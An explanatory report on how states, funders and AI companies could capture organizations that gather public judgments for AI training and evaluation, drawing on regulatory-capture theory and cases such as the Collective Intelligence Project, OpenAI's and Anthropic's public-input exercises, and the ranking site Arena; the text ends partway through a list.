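# Protecting organizations that collect human values for AI from capture by states, funders or platforms

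## Organizations that collect human judgments for AI

Developers of AI chatbots depend on human judgments to decide how their systems should behave. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This training does not determine whether the model should help with a question about picking locks, how it should describe a dispute over abortion, or when it should admit doubt, so people have to judge which answers are better. Some of these people work for the developer or its contractors, and others answer surveys or vote on public websites.

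An *elicitation body* (short for value-elicitation institution) is an organization that collects human judgments or values for use in building, steering or evaluating AI. These bodies vary widely in who funds them and who asks the questions. In all of them, a government, donor or AI company that can distort the judgments can also distort what the AI systems do or what the public believes about those systems.

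### How judgments become model behaviour

One route runs through preference comparisons. As Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, explains for non-specialists, a model produces alternative answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score that fits the recorded choices. In the usual form, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

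$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. From then on the reward model stands in for the raters, even on questions none of them saw.

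Human judgments can also be supplied as written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, the company writes a list of principles (a "constitution"), and a grader model picks whichever of two answers better fits a given principle. These machine choices replace most of the human ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values, describes a shift from human annotators towards synthetic data and AI judges. Most of the papers did not define "values" and used preferences as a proxy. When AI judges apply written principles, much of the human contribution is a short text instead of a large set of ratings, so it matters more who writes the text.

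Evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts with criteria for grading the answers, work less directly. An evaluation changes a model only if the developer trains towards a better score, or if buyers and regulators look at the scores. Dai (2026) makes the case for public feedback in *Who is the public?* by arguing that evaluations can influence consequential decisions, so evaluations made from the public's experience could give the public some influence too.

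### Four kinds of elicitation body

The Collective Intelligence Project is a nonprofit that works on surveys and evaluations. Its Global Dialogues are recurring online deliberations in which people around the world answer structured questions about AI, aided by machine translation and AI facilitation. *Democracy and AI* (2025), its review of the year, reports six dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries. The project's other main product, Weval, is a platform where doctors, academics and civil-society groups can write tests for AI models without programming. One such test, on political bias, came from a deliberation among about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives that produced 400 prompts and 107 grading criteria. In October 2026 the project described a newer evaluation, on free expression, that drew on 2,200 people in the United States,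 Britain and India.

Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, writes that it uses the views gathered in Global Dialogues as "ground truth" for evaluations, meaning the answers against which models are scored. A shift in the survey therefore changes models' scores.

Public ranking sites collect judgments from anyone who visits. On Arena, the best-known of these sites, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer. The site combines the votes into a ranking. Arena began as a university project and is now a company with investors.

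Commercial labelling firms such as Scale AI, in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025, recruit paid raters and sell their judgments to developers. Outsiders see little of this work. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation for six model families from five companies. The form of the annotation task was mostly clear, but the companies gave limited detail on how they selected and trained annotators, chose prompts and filtered the data.

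Finally, a lab can run an exercise itself, alone or with a partner. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the experiment, starts from a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones to decide how language models behave. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an open-source site where people vote on short statements and add their own (Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2023). The organizers turned the results into 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's existing constitution (Axios, *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people*, 2023).

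Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less stereotype bias on all nine social dimensions tested, especially disability. Anthropic suggests that the disability result reflects the public constitution's greater emphasis on accessibility. The effect was small and appeared in only one of a handful of evaluations, but it is direct evidence that changing the principles changes how the model behaves.

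In 2025, OpenAI ran its own exercise on its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each, and explained their choices. Anthropic (2026) later published the first *Anthropic Public Record*, a larger and more conventional exercise that surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Anthropic plans to repeat it regularly.

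### From funding to uptake

Turning an idea for an exercise into a change in an AI system takes seven steps: funding, choice of questions, recruitment, instructions, aggregation, publication and uptake. The four steps from choice of questions through aggregation determine what the results can show, and together they make up an organization's *criteria*. Its *outputs* are the datasets, rankings, reports and recommendations that it publishes or delivers. *Uptake* is whether a developer or government acts on them. Different people decide at each step, and an outsider who wants a different result has different ways to influence it at each one.

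**Funding.** A donor, a customer or the lab itself decides whether an exercise happens. An outsider can offer money, withdraw it, or tie it to a topic. Under its published policy, the Collective Intelligence Project runs only on charitable donations and currently accepts no money from commercial partnerships or contracts. AI labs, governments and civil-society groups take part as partners. In its review of 2025, the organization thanks 16 individuals and families and six other funders: Fast Forward, the Future of Life Institute, Google.org, the Omidyar Network, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The partners listed in the same review include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral AI.

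The policy leaves several things open. Google.org is the charitable arm of Google, which makes the Gemini models, so the policy allows a gift from an AI company's philanthropy but not a contract with the company. The Collective Intelligence Project names its funders without amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether losing one donor would close the organization. The word "currently" allows the policy to change. Perhaps the largest gap is that the policy does not mention help in kind, such as staff time, computing or access to models. In the 2023 experiment, Anthropic trained the models, and the team doubted that it could have trained them without working closely with the method's original developers. A nonprofit that refuses a lab's money may still be unable to do the work without the lab. The policy would not rule out a donor or partner influencing a result, though none of this shows that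 one has.

**Choice of questions.** Whoever writes the questions decides which topics the public can give opinions on. In the 2023 experiment, the organizers supplied 21 example statements, some drawn from Anthropic's own constitution, and participants could add their own. Anthropic thinks the examples made little difference because so many statements came from the public. OpenAI selected its prompts in advance and lists this among its study's limitations, because the selection shaped the feedback. According to its *Global Dialogues* page, the Collective Intelligence Project lets research labs, AI companies, civil-society organizations and governments submit questions "in pursuit of their own agendas". A partner whose question is accepted can influence the results without altering any answers, and on a questionnaire of limited length, each accepted question takes the place of another.

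The format of a question matters as much as its subject. In the *Anthropic Public Record*, respondents could pick only three hopes for AI from a list of 17, but could flag as many of the 20 harms as they wished. 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% worried about job losses. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures are not comparable, so they do not show that fear outweighs hope.

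**Recruitment.** Organizers set the rules for who may take part, and a survey company usually finds the participants. The 2023 experiment aimed for a sample representative of American adults by age, gender, income and geography. It then admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilot participants recruited without this filter had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter also excluded people who had paid AI no attention, some of whom it will affect anyway. OpenAI required participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. An outsider could press for a narrower population or influence the company that supplies the panel. An open ranking site is even easier to manipulate, because anyone who can pose as many visitors can cast many votes.

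Participants need instructions on what to judge and what counts as a valid contribution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project agreed on grounds for removing statements, including hatefulness, irrelevance, bad formatting, technical infeasibility, and a focus on product features rather than values. The Collective Intelligence Project then applied these rules by itself. After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of those submitted. One rejected statement would have restricted access to AI for people with criminal records. Anthropic concedes that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

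In commercial labelling, the client can write the guidelines and is entitled to, since it is buying the work. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which objective should win when two conflict, such as helpfulness and avoiding harm. Someone later in the process, possibly a rater, then has to settle the conflict. OpenAI's participants had the opposite problem because they judged each case in isolation, and could approve of erotica without having to weigh the safety of children.

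**Aggregation.** Changing the rule for combining answers can reverse a result even when no participant changes their mind. Suppose 70% of participants belong to one opinion group and 30% to another, and a statement wins 90% support in the first and 20% in the second. The statement has 69% support overall, so it passes under majority rule, but it fails under a rule that requires agreement within both groups. The 2023 experiment used the second kind of rule because Polis had found two opinion groups. That rule excluded two opposed statements, one putting the common good ahead of individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. As a result, the public constitution took no position on a question that divided the public.

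The organizers also merged similar statements and reworded them to suit the training method. For example, they combined three statements against racism and sexism into one principle. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would have preserved majority opinion better in some respects, and the team was not sure that it had chosen well. OpenAI used a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, for part of this step. The model ranked the same answers that participants had ranked, but according to the Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that the choice of model affects how the ranker interprets the Spec, so the 80% figure depends partly on a tool owned by the company being assessed.

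Whoever owns the data decides whether to publish it. Anthropic released the 2023 data and code from before and after processing, and OpenAI released its dataset of public inputs. The Collective Intelligence Project promises on its *Global Dialogues Challenge* page that the Global Dialogues dataset will always be open-source. Outsiders who have the raw answers can test whether a different aggregation rule gives the same result. But companies may treat data they buy for training as a proprietary advantage over competitors. A client whose contract gives it control over release can withhold a result or delay it until it no longer matters.

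The developer almost always decides which proposals to adopt. OpenAI internally reviewed proposals drawn from participants' answers, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it says that changes to higher-authority parts of its Model Spec are less likely to be adopted. In October 2026 it reorganized the whole document around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

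Anthropic's 2023 experiment produced a test model, while Claude itself used a constitution curated by employees at the time. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) now covers its general-access models. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Anthropic makes the decisions under this constitution, and that more thorough documents of this kind leave less room for democratic argument.

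An elicitation body can try to secure an audience beforehand. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes an earlier exercise in which OpenAI served as a "committed audience", and the report prints OpenAI's response. A promise to listen has some value because people can notice if the company doesn't respond, but it does not oblige the company to change a model. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the users of findings from its Global Dialogues. This is the project's own account, and it does not identify a particular model that changed as a result. Governments can also influence whether developers act on the findings through what they buy. The project hopes that Samiksha, its set of evaluations for India, will inform Indian government procurement.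 If a ministry made a good score a condition of purchase, developers would have a much stronger reason to care how the body sets its criteria.

### Why control is worth having

More than a billion people use AI systems, and most of the choices that shape the answers they get are defaults. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful". The exercises of 2023 and 2025 each had about 1,000 participants. If one such exercise set a default for a billion users, each participant would represent about a million people, and whoever wrote the questions or chose the aggregation rule would have more influence than any participant. A government or company with a stake in the result could find it far easier to pressure one small organization than to persuade the public.

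AI companies also stand to gain credibility from capturing these organizations. In an Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, while 43% trusted independent experts. A company that could quietly steer an outside body would get the default it wanted and could claim that the public had chosen it.

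## What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had allowed no new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

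Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the words "regulatory capture" in the article. He also set a low bar for proof, inferring a rule's purpose from which groups gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed. Similarly, if a survey about AI finds that the public wants cautious chatbots, the result benefits any company that already sells one, but that benefit is not evidence that the company influenced the result.

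Some later definitions are even looser. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on AI and the law, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". That would cover ordinary lobbying. *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016), in The Regulatory Review, describes a panel where much of the discussion was about how to tell capture from mere influence.

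Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should

- define the public interest in a form that evidence or argument could defeat;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards a special interest;
- show that the special interest acted, and meant to act, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that a group had a motive to capture an organization, or benefited from its decisions, is not enough to establish capture. In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter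 as proof of capture, but it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

An elicitation body is *captured* when the actions of an outside state, funder or platform (the *captor*) lastingly redirect the body's criteria or outputs from its stated purpose towards the captor's interest. A *platform* is a company whose product the body judges, or through which the body reaches people or has any effect. This definition of capture keeps the structure of Carpenter and Moss's test but replaces the public interest with the body's stated purpose, a change that needs to be justified.

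### A purpose to depart from

Carpenter and Moss leave it to whoever alleges capture to propose and defend a measure of the public interest. They mention the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economists as possibilities. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, Wallach calls their definition exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, and even there they find capture hard to prove.

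Wallach gives the example of a contributor to the book who treats opposition to the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as the work of a captor. But the statute the agency relied on would arguably have forced cigarettes off the legal market, and a person could oppose that without caring how tobacco companies fared.

Capture is even harder to identify in a body that elicits values. A food-safety agency can at least count poisonings, but a body that asks how a chatbot should discuss abortion exists because people disagree, so there is no agreed answer to check its results against. Someone who calls its survey captured because the answers were too permissive is only restating a view about abortion. Wallach also complains that people who allege capture don't have to explain why a policy is bad, because anyone who defends it looks like a tool of special interests.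 People on the losing side of a survey about values will be tempted to allege capture for the same reason.

The reply is to judge the body by its published purpose and method. Carpenter and Moss do something close to this for *corrosive capture*, their term for firms weakening regulation instead of acquiring it. They allow the weakening of a rule to be measured against what the legislature intended. If a body has promised to sample adults in 20 countries, publish every question and combine the answers by a stated rule, an outsider can check whether it kept those promises without having an opinion on abortion.

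This works only where the published terms are specific. "Bringing the public's voice into AI" rules out almost nothing, so capture has to be judged mostly against the published method, and some bodies have not published one. Chalkidis checked developers' documentation against ten questions, including who had decided on the objectives and whether anyone had filtered the human judgments afterwards. It was often unclear who had decided on the objectives. Chalkidis left the French developer Mistral out of the survey because its papers did not meaningfully discuss such practices. Where a labelling firm follows a client's confidential guidelines, outsiders cannot tell whether capture has occurred.

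Organizations that collect values have good reasons to change their methods, as the organizers of the 2023 constitution experiment did when pilot participants were confused. A baseline that could never change would lock in mistakes. Outsiders need a dated record of each version, with reasons, so they can tell whether a change was made before the answers came in or after somebody disliked them.

The most serious weakness of defining capture as redirection is that it misses control by founders. A company that sets up a body and writes its charter to suit itself has no need to redirect it, because the body serves the company by following the charter. A published baseline can reveal later drift, but not a problem that was there from the start. A partial remedy is to count what the body tells the public as part of its stated purpose. If it advertises itself as independent while its charter lets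 the company choose the questions, the discrepancy is visible. If it openly calls itself the company's research panel, critics may still object to it, but not on the grounds of capture.

### A shift that leaves every answer intact

Once there is a baseline, the next step is to show that the criteria or outputs moved away from it. A captor who controls the rule for combining answers can shift the outputs without falsifying any data.

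Suppose 1,000 participants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, vote on two statements, one of which the body will adopt.

| | Approval in A (600 people) | Approval in B (400 people) | Overall approval | Lowest group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 20% | 62% | 20% |
| Statement Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Suppose an organization asks 600 people in group A and 400 in group B whether they approve of two statements, X and Y. X is approved by 540 people in group A and 80 in group B, and Y by 360 and 240. X wins on overall approval, 62% to 60%. If the organization instead ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, Y wins, 60% to 20%. Whoever chooses the ranking rule can therefore decide which statement wins, even though every answer in the published dataset is genuine.

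Both rules are defensible. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) gives the standard forms for individuals: utilitarian aggregation gives each person a weight of 1/n, and egalitarian aggregation puts all the weight on the worst-off person. No formula combines the two. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) shows that a rule that always does the best it can for the worst-off person cannot also be majoritarian. Adding people to one side can change a majority verdict but not an egalitarian compromise. In the example, if group A grew from 600 people to six million, Y would still win by lowest group approval.

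Recruitment can also change which option wins. If *p* is group A's share of the sample, X's overall approval is 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which exceeds Y's 60% only when *p* is above about 57%. If a recruiter brings in 570 people from A and 430 from B, Y wins by 60% to 59.9%, under the same rule that earlier favoured X. Y also wins if the two groups' approval rates are averaged with equal weight, which gives X 55%.

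No one can tell from the numbers alone whether anything improper happened. It would be a shift if the body had announced the lowest-group rule in advance, then switched to overall approval after a funder who favoured X had seen the figures. Without an announced rule, there would be nothing to compare the choice with, which is a strong practical reason to announce one.

Carpenter and Moss require the redirection to be consistent or repeated. This requirement suits an agency that issues rules every month better than a body that runs one large survey a year. A single intervention can have lasting effects if developers keep training and testing models on the resulting dataset and nobody corrects it. The word "lasting" in the definition is meant to cover such cases. An intervention that the body finds and reverses the next week does not count as capture.

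Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss distinguish *weak capture*, where special interests reduce the value of regulation but the public is still better off with it, from *strong capture*, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with entirely different regulation. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common and object to treating every instance of capture as a reason for abolition. An elicitation body can also be weakly captured. A survey that drops one of its twenty topics to please a donor may still be accurate on the other nineteen. A body is strongly captured when its results are worse than having none, because they lend public authority to what the captor had already decided.

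### An act by the captor

A shift can have innocent causes, such as a budget cut, the departure of a competent statistician or a translation error. ProMarket, a publication on regulation and competition, notes that agencies may depart from legislative intent because of industry pressure or for reasons unrelated to capture, and that few analyses have separated the two. The definition of capture therefore requires some action by the outside party.

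Carpenter and Moss require intent as well as action, and accept that they will miss some real cases as a result. The strongest objection comes from James Kwak, in the book they edited. He describes *cultural capture*, in which regulators adopt an industry's view because they identify with its people, defer to their status or want to avoid conflict with people they meet often. This involves no bribery, and the regulator may not notice it. Kwak concedes that such cases may fail the editors' test but thinks scholars should study them anyway. The editors don't require the regulator to be aware of the influence, but they do require that the firms deliberately set out to shape the climate of opinion for their own benefit.

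In this report, capture requires an identifiable act, regardless of motive, because outsiders can sometimes document a contract clause, an email or a withdrawn grant but can hardly ever document a state of mind. This definition is a compromise, since it includes some cases where a funder did harm unintentionally. It still excludes the general influence of working in a close-knit field.

Precautions against capture can require less evidence than accusations of it. An organization can refuse money from the companies it evaluates without proving that such money has ever biased a result, much as a court can make a judge who owns shares in a company step aside without alleging that the judge is corrupt.

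### Neighbouring problems

Much of the influence on an elicitation body is legitimate, and some of it is useful. Reiss (2014), writing about regulators, argues that a close relationship with industry can improve an agency's information, increase compliance and prevent unintended harm. AI labs know which principles a training method can use, and a body that refused to listen to them would make avoidable mistakes. But a good argument and successful pressure can leave the same evidence. Susan Webb Yackee, studying American transport rules, inferred capture from businesses' sustained involvement and consistent success. Wallach objects that it was impossible to tell from her data whether businesses were in control or "winning arguments legitimately". A body can make the distinction easier by recording who asked for each change and what reason they gave. If the staff would have accepted the same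 reason from a critic of the company, the influence was probably legitimate.

Accountability is pressure on an organization to fulfil its stated purpose. A donor who demands audited accounts, or a legislator who asks why a survey left out rural people, is holding the organization to what it promised. The same demands can be a means of capture if people make them only after an unwelcome finding.

Corruption is the misuse of a position for private gain, and it can occur without capture. There were documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. According to Wallach's summary of his chapter, Christopher Carrigan nevertheless concludes that the agency was not captured, because a broad public consensus supported its emphasis on producing energy. Capture can also occur without corruption,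 since a director who needs a lab's computing power may give way to the lab without gaining anything personally.

Participants can also manipulate an organization, for example by casting thousands of votes under false identities. This deceives the organization about what people think, whereas capture changes what it decides to ask or publish.

A developer can also ignore the result. OpenAI set aside some of the proposals drawn from its 2025 exercise, but this wasn't capture because it didn't change the answers or the method. It would become capture if a company told an independent body which subjects it would never act on, and the body then stopped asking about them.

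### How a captor gets its way

There is little direct research on the capture of organizations that collect human values for AI. Two studies of AI policy offer the closest evidence about methods, but they differ a good deal in what they can support.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grant-makers in January and February 2024, most of them in the United States. They showed the interviewees a table of ways industry influences policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and information management in 9. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Between them, the interviewees named 14 different goals that regulation in the public interest should serve,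 which supports the worry about baselines.

The sample was small and not random, and the researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. A prepared table may have prompted people to name what was on it. The interviews are also old. When they took place, no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts had little to say about how companies influence enforcement.

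Birhane and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms of capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and developed a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories. Pairs of coders then searched 100 articles for them. Of these articles, 25 were drawn at random from a collection the experts had made, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The coders found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

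By Carpenter and Moss's test, the 249 instances are reports of attempted or alleged influence, and each would need evidence of a resulting shift in policy before it counted as capture. The list includes hyping a technology and complaining of unfair rules, which companies can do without changing any policy, and the team says that its results are not evidence about effects on regulation. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a summary of the project, describes capture as public bodies coming to act for corporations rather than people, with no mention of intent. The count also needs caution because the two coders, working separately, chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped on 44 and agreed on nothing in 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The results varied by source, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection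 and 3% of those from Reuters.

The two studies are more useful for identifying channels of capture than for measuring how often anyone uses them. Even less is known about how often they are used on elicitation bodies. Seven channels matter for these bodies.

Money is the obvious means of capture, though the interviews suggest that it often works by selection. One expert said companies can support researchers who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". A funder who does this with several survey groups has not captured any of them, since each carries on as before, but the funder has changed which groups survive. The definition does not cover this problem when applied to one organization at a time.

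A captor who appoints the director or the methods committee gains influence over every later decision without having to ask for anything afterwards. The interviewees described companies paying for government staff positions that had no other funding, and a lab could lend an engineer to an elicitation body in the same way.

Access means models, data and computing power. Academics without large computers depend on companies that have them, and one interviewee thought this steered research towards what is useful to those companies. Luigi Zingales, in Carpenter and Moss's volume, sees the same dependence among economists who need data that only private firms hold.

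Agenda-setting led the interview results for good reason, since it includes the choice of measurements as well as topics. One expert complained that companies present demographic diversity in generated text and images as the height of AI ethics, when it isn't even a sliver of the problems. An elicitation body that adopted such a measure would miss most of what matters, even if the opinions it collected were sincere.

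Controlling information is a subtler means of capture. Wei and colleagues describe firms withholding details of their training data while publicizing favourable uses of their products. Participants in a deliberation often know little about AI beforehand, so whoever writes the briefing or chooses which version of a model they see can sway their answers.

Career prospects can influence people even when no one has offered them a job. Zingales argues that economists soften their views to keep corporate opportunities open. In AI, the pool of people is small. One interviewee recalled asking a group of researchers, all sharply critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. A body whose staff expect their next job to come from a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with that lab, though past employment often brings real expertise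 and doesn't show that anyone's judgment can be bought.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish threats from bribes because a regulator who wants to serve the public, and would refuse a bribe, may still back down when faced with a lawsuit or a political attack. None of Wei's interviewees reported private threats in American AI policy, but a nonprofit with a dozen employees would still be vulnerable, because a single lawsuit or the loss of access to a model could stop its work.

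### Four hard cases

If a foundation pays for a survey on AI in schools but leaves the questions, the sample and the analysis to the body, that is not capture. Donors have to choose among topics, and a body that discloses the arrangement has hidden nothing. It becomes capture if the body's purpose is to let the public decide what matters and one funder's topics fill the programme year after year. A company that pays for ten surveys on a chatbot's tone and none on its safety can keep an awkward subject off the record even if every question is worded fairly. The company's series of grants is then the act that redirects a criterion, in this case the choice of topic.

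If an elected government sets up an elicitation body by law and confines it to AI in public services, that restriction is not capture, because the law defines the body's purpose. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation through electorally sanctioned mechanisms is less likely to be capture than deregulation that an agency starts by itself. In the same volume, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer use American mine safety to argue that an agency critics call captured may be following the voters' choice of a pro-business government. Legislatures can themselves be captured, and a narrow remit can be a bad one, but those are criticisms of the law, not the body. However, if the law allows a question on police use of AI and a minister telephones the director to have it removed, the minister is attempting capture.

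Suppose a lab funds a study, receives an unwelcome result and shelves it. How to judge this depends largely on what the body that ran the study had promised. A labelling firm that delivers private data to a client has done its job, and the lab is free to decide whether to use the results. A body that promises the public open results has let the funder override its purpose. Shelving one study is suppression, but if the funder has a standing veto over publication, the body is captured, even if every study is sound. If a lab commissions ten studies and shelves the four that went against it, readers see only the six favourable ones.

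In the last case, staff are drafting a report that ranks a company's model near the bottom. Without any contact from the company, they change "unsafe" to "less consistent" and move the ranking to an appendix because they want to keep their access to its models. The report is now as misleading in the company's favour as it would be if the company had asked for the changes. But the company has done nothing in this case, so under the definition this is self-censorship, not capture. An investigator should ask why the staff were afraid. If the company cut off another evaluator after a harsh report last year, or wrote a clause into the access agreement that lets it withdraw at will and then mentioned the clause, the company has acted, and the softening may be the intended effect. If there is no such history, the fault lies with the body and the dependence it has accepted.

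## Dependence on funders and on the companies being judged

An elicitation body depends on a payer if losing that payer's money would force it to cut its work or close. Three quantities show how serious the dependence is:

- the largest payer's share of the body's income;
- how many months the body could keep running without that payer;
- whether the payer has a stake in the result.

A health charity that provides 80% of the money for a survey on chatbots could end the survey by withdrawing. But it has little reason to prefer one answer to another, whereas an AI company that provides 20% may care a great deal about which answers people give.

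If a body spends what it earns and then loses a payer, its reserves last *R*/*s* months, where *R* is the reserves measured in months of spending and *s* is the departing payer's share of income, because the reserves only have to replace that share. With three months of reserves, a body that loses a payer providing 80% of its income can carry on for less than four months. If five payers provide 16% each and one leaves, it can carry on for almost 19 months, which is usually long enough to find another.

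That comparison assumes that the five payers decide independently. Suppose each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they do decide independently, the chance that all five leave is one in 100,000. If the same event would make them all leave together, the chance is 10%, and the body would then be back to less than four months.

Five AI companies supporting the body would have conflicting interests on some matters and shared interests on others. If one company pressed the body to rank its model higher, a rival's model would move down, and the rival would have reason to object. But all five might dislike a survey on whether to pause AI development, or a test that every model fails. Each could withdraw without any agreement with the others, and the body's staff would know this before they chose the topic.

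Outsiders can seldom calculate these figures. Arena, the public ranking site, publishes its total revenue but not what each customer pays.

### How Arena came to sell to the companies it ranks

Arena is the best-documented case of a body that takes money from the companies it judges. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, described its funding and costs in Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026). The venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia gave the group grants before it had committed to starting a business. The founders considered staying academic or becoming a nonprofit, but thought neither would bring in enough money. The site is expensive to run because Arena pays the labs for the answers its visitors read, with the same discounts as other large customers.

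In April 2025 the founders set up a company, Arena Intelligence, and promised that the site would stay neutral and free of corporate influence (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The business then grew quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million seed round |
| September 2025 | First paid product, AI Evaluations |
| December 2025 | Annualized revenue passes $30 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million raised at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
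| June 2026 | Annualized revenue reaches $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million raised at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

Through AI Evaluations, Arena sells labs and other businesses an assessment of their models by its visitors. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that buyers also get samples of the underlying feedback. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) points out that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue does not recur as subscription revenue does. A lab unhappy with Arena could buy less without cancelling anything.

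OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are Arena's customers, but none of them appears in its published lists of investors. Press accounts have blurred this distinction. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026) calls the ranked companies Arena's "backers" and asks whether taking money from these three is a conflict of interest. According to Arena, the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the January round, and six other venture firms took part. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Salesforce and Dell also took part through their investment arms. Both companies sell AI products or the hardware that runs them, so some of Arena's shareholders have an interest in the industry.

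Labs pay Arena for services. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organizations that use Arena's evaluations to refine their models, and reports that Arena earns its revenue from labs and other businesses. The leading labs are therefore customers, or at least users. None is a known shareholder, but an indirect stake is still possible, since a venture fund can own shares in both Arena and a lab that Arena ranks.

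How much Arena depends on any one lab is unclear. The research firm Sacra infers from the speed of growth, not from any disclosure, that the early revenue came mainly from a few labs and large enterprises. Arena could probably survive the loss of its largest customer for a long time, because the October round alone brought in as much as two years of revenue at the June rate. But its venture investors valued it at roughly 30 times its annualized revenue, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, so losing Google or OpenAI could badly damage its next valuation.

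The labs need Arena too. They routinely cite its rankings when they launch models. A lab that left would have trouble finding a similar service, since The Next Web reports that Yupp, the only other startup built on crowdsourced comparisons of models, shut down in March 2026.

### The case for structural neutrality

The founders argue that the labs' payments cannot affect the ranking because of how Arena is set up. TechCrunch discusses this under the name "structural neutrality". In the Latent Space interview, Angelopoulos relied on four premises:

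1. Arena makes essentially no money from the public ranking, which he calls "a charity" and "a loss leader".
2. No company can pay to be on the ranking or to be taken off it.
3. Every released model is listed, whatever its score.
4. The score comes only from the votes of millions of visitors, who keep asking new questions.

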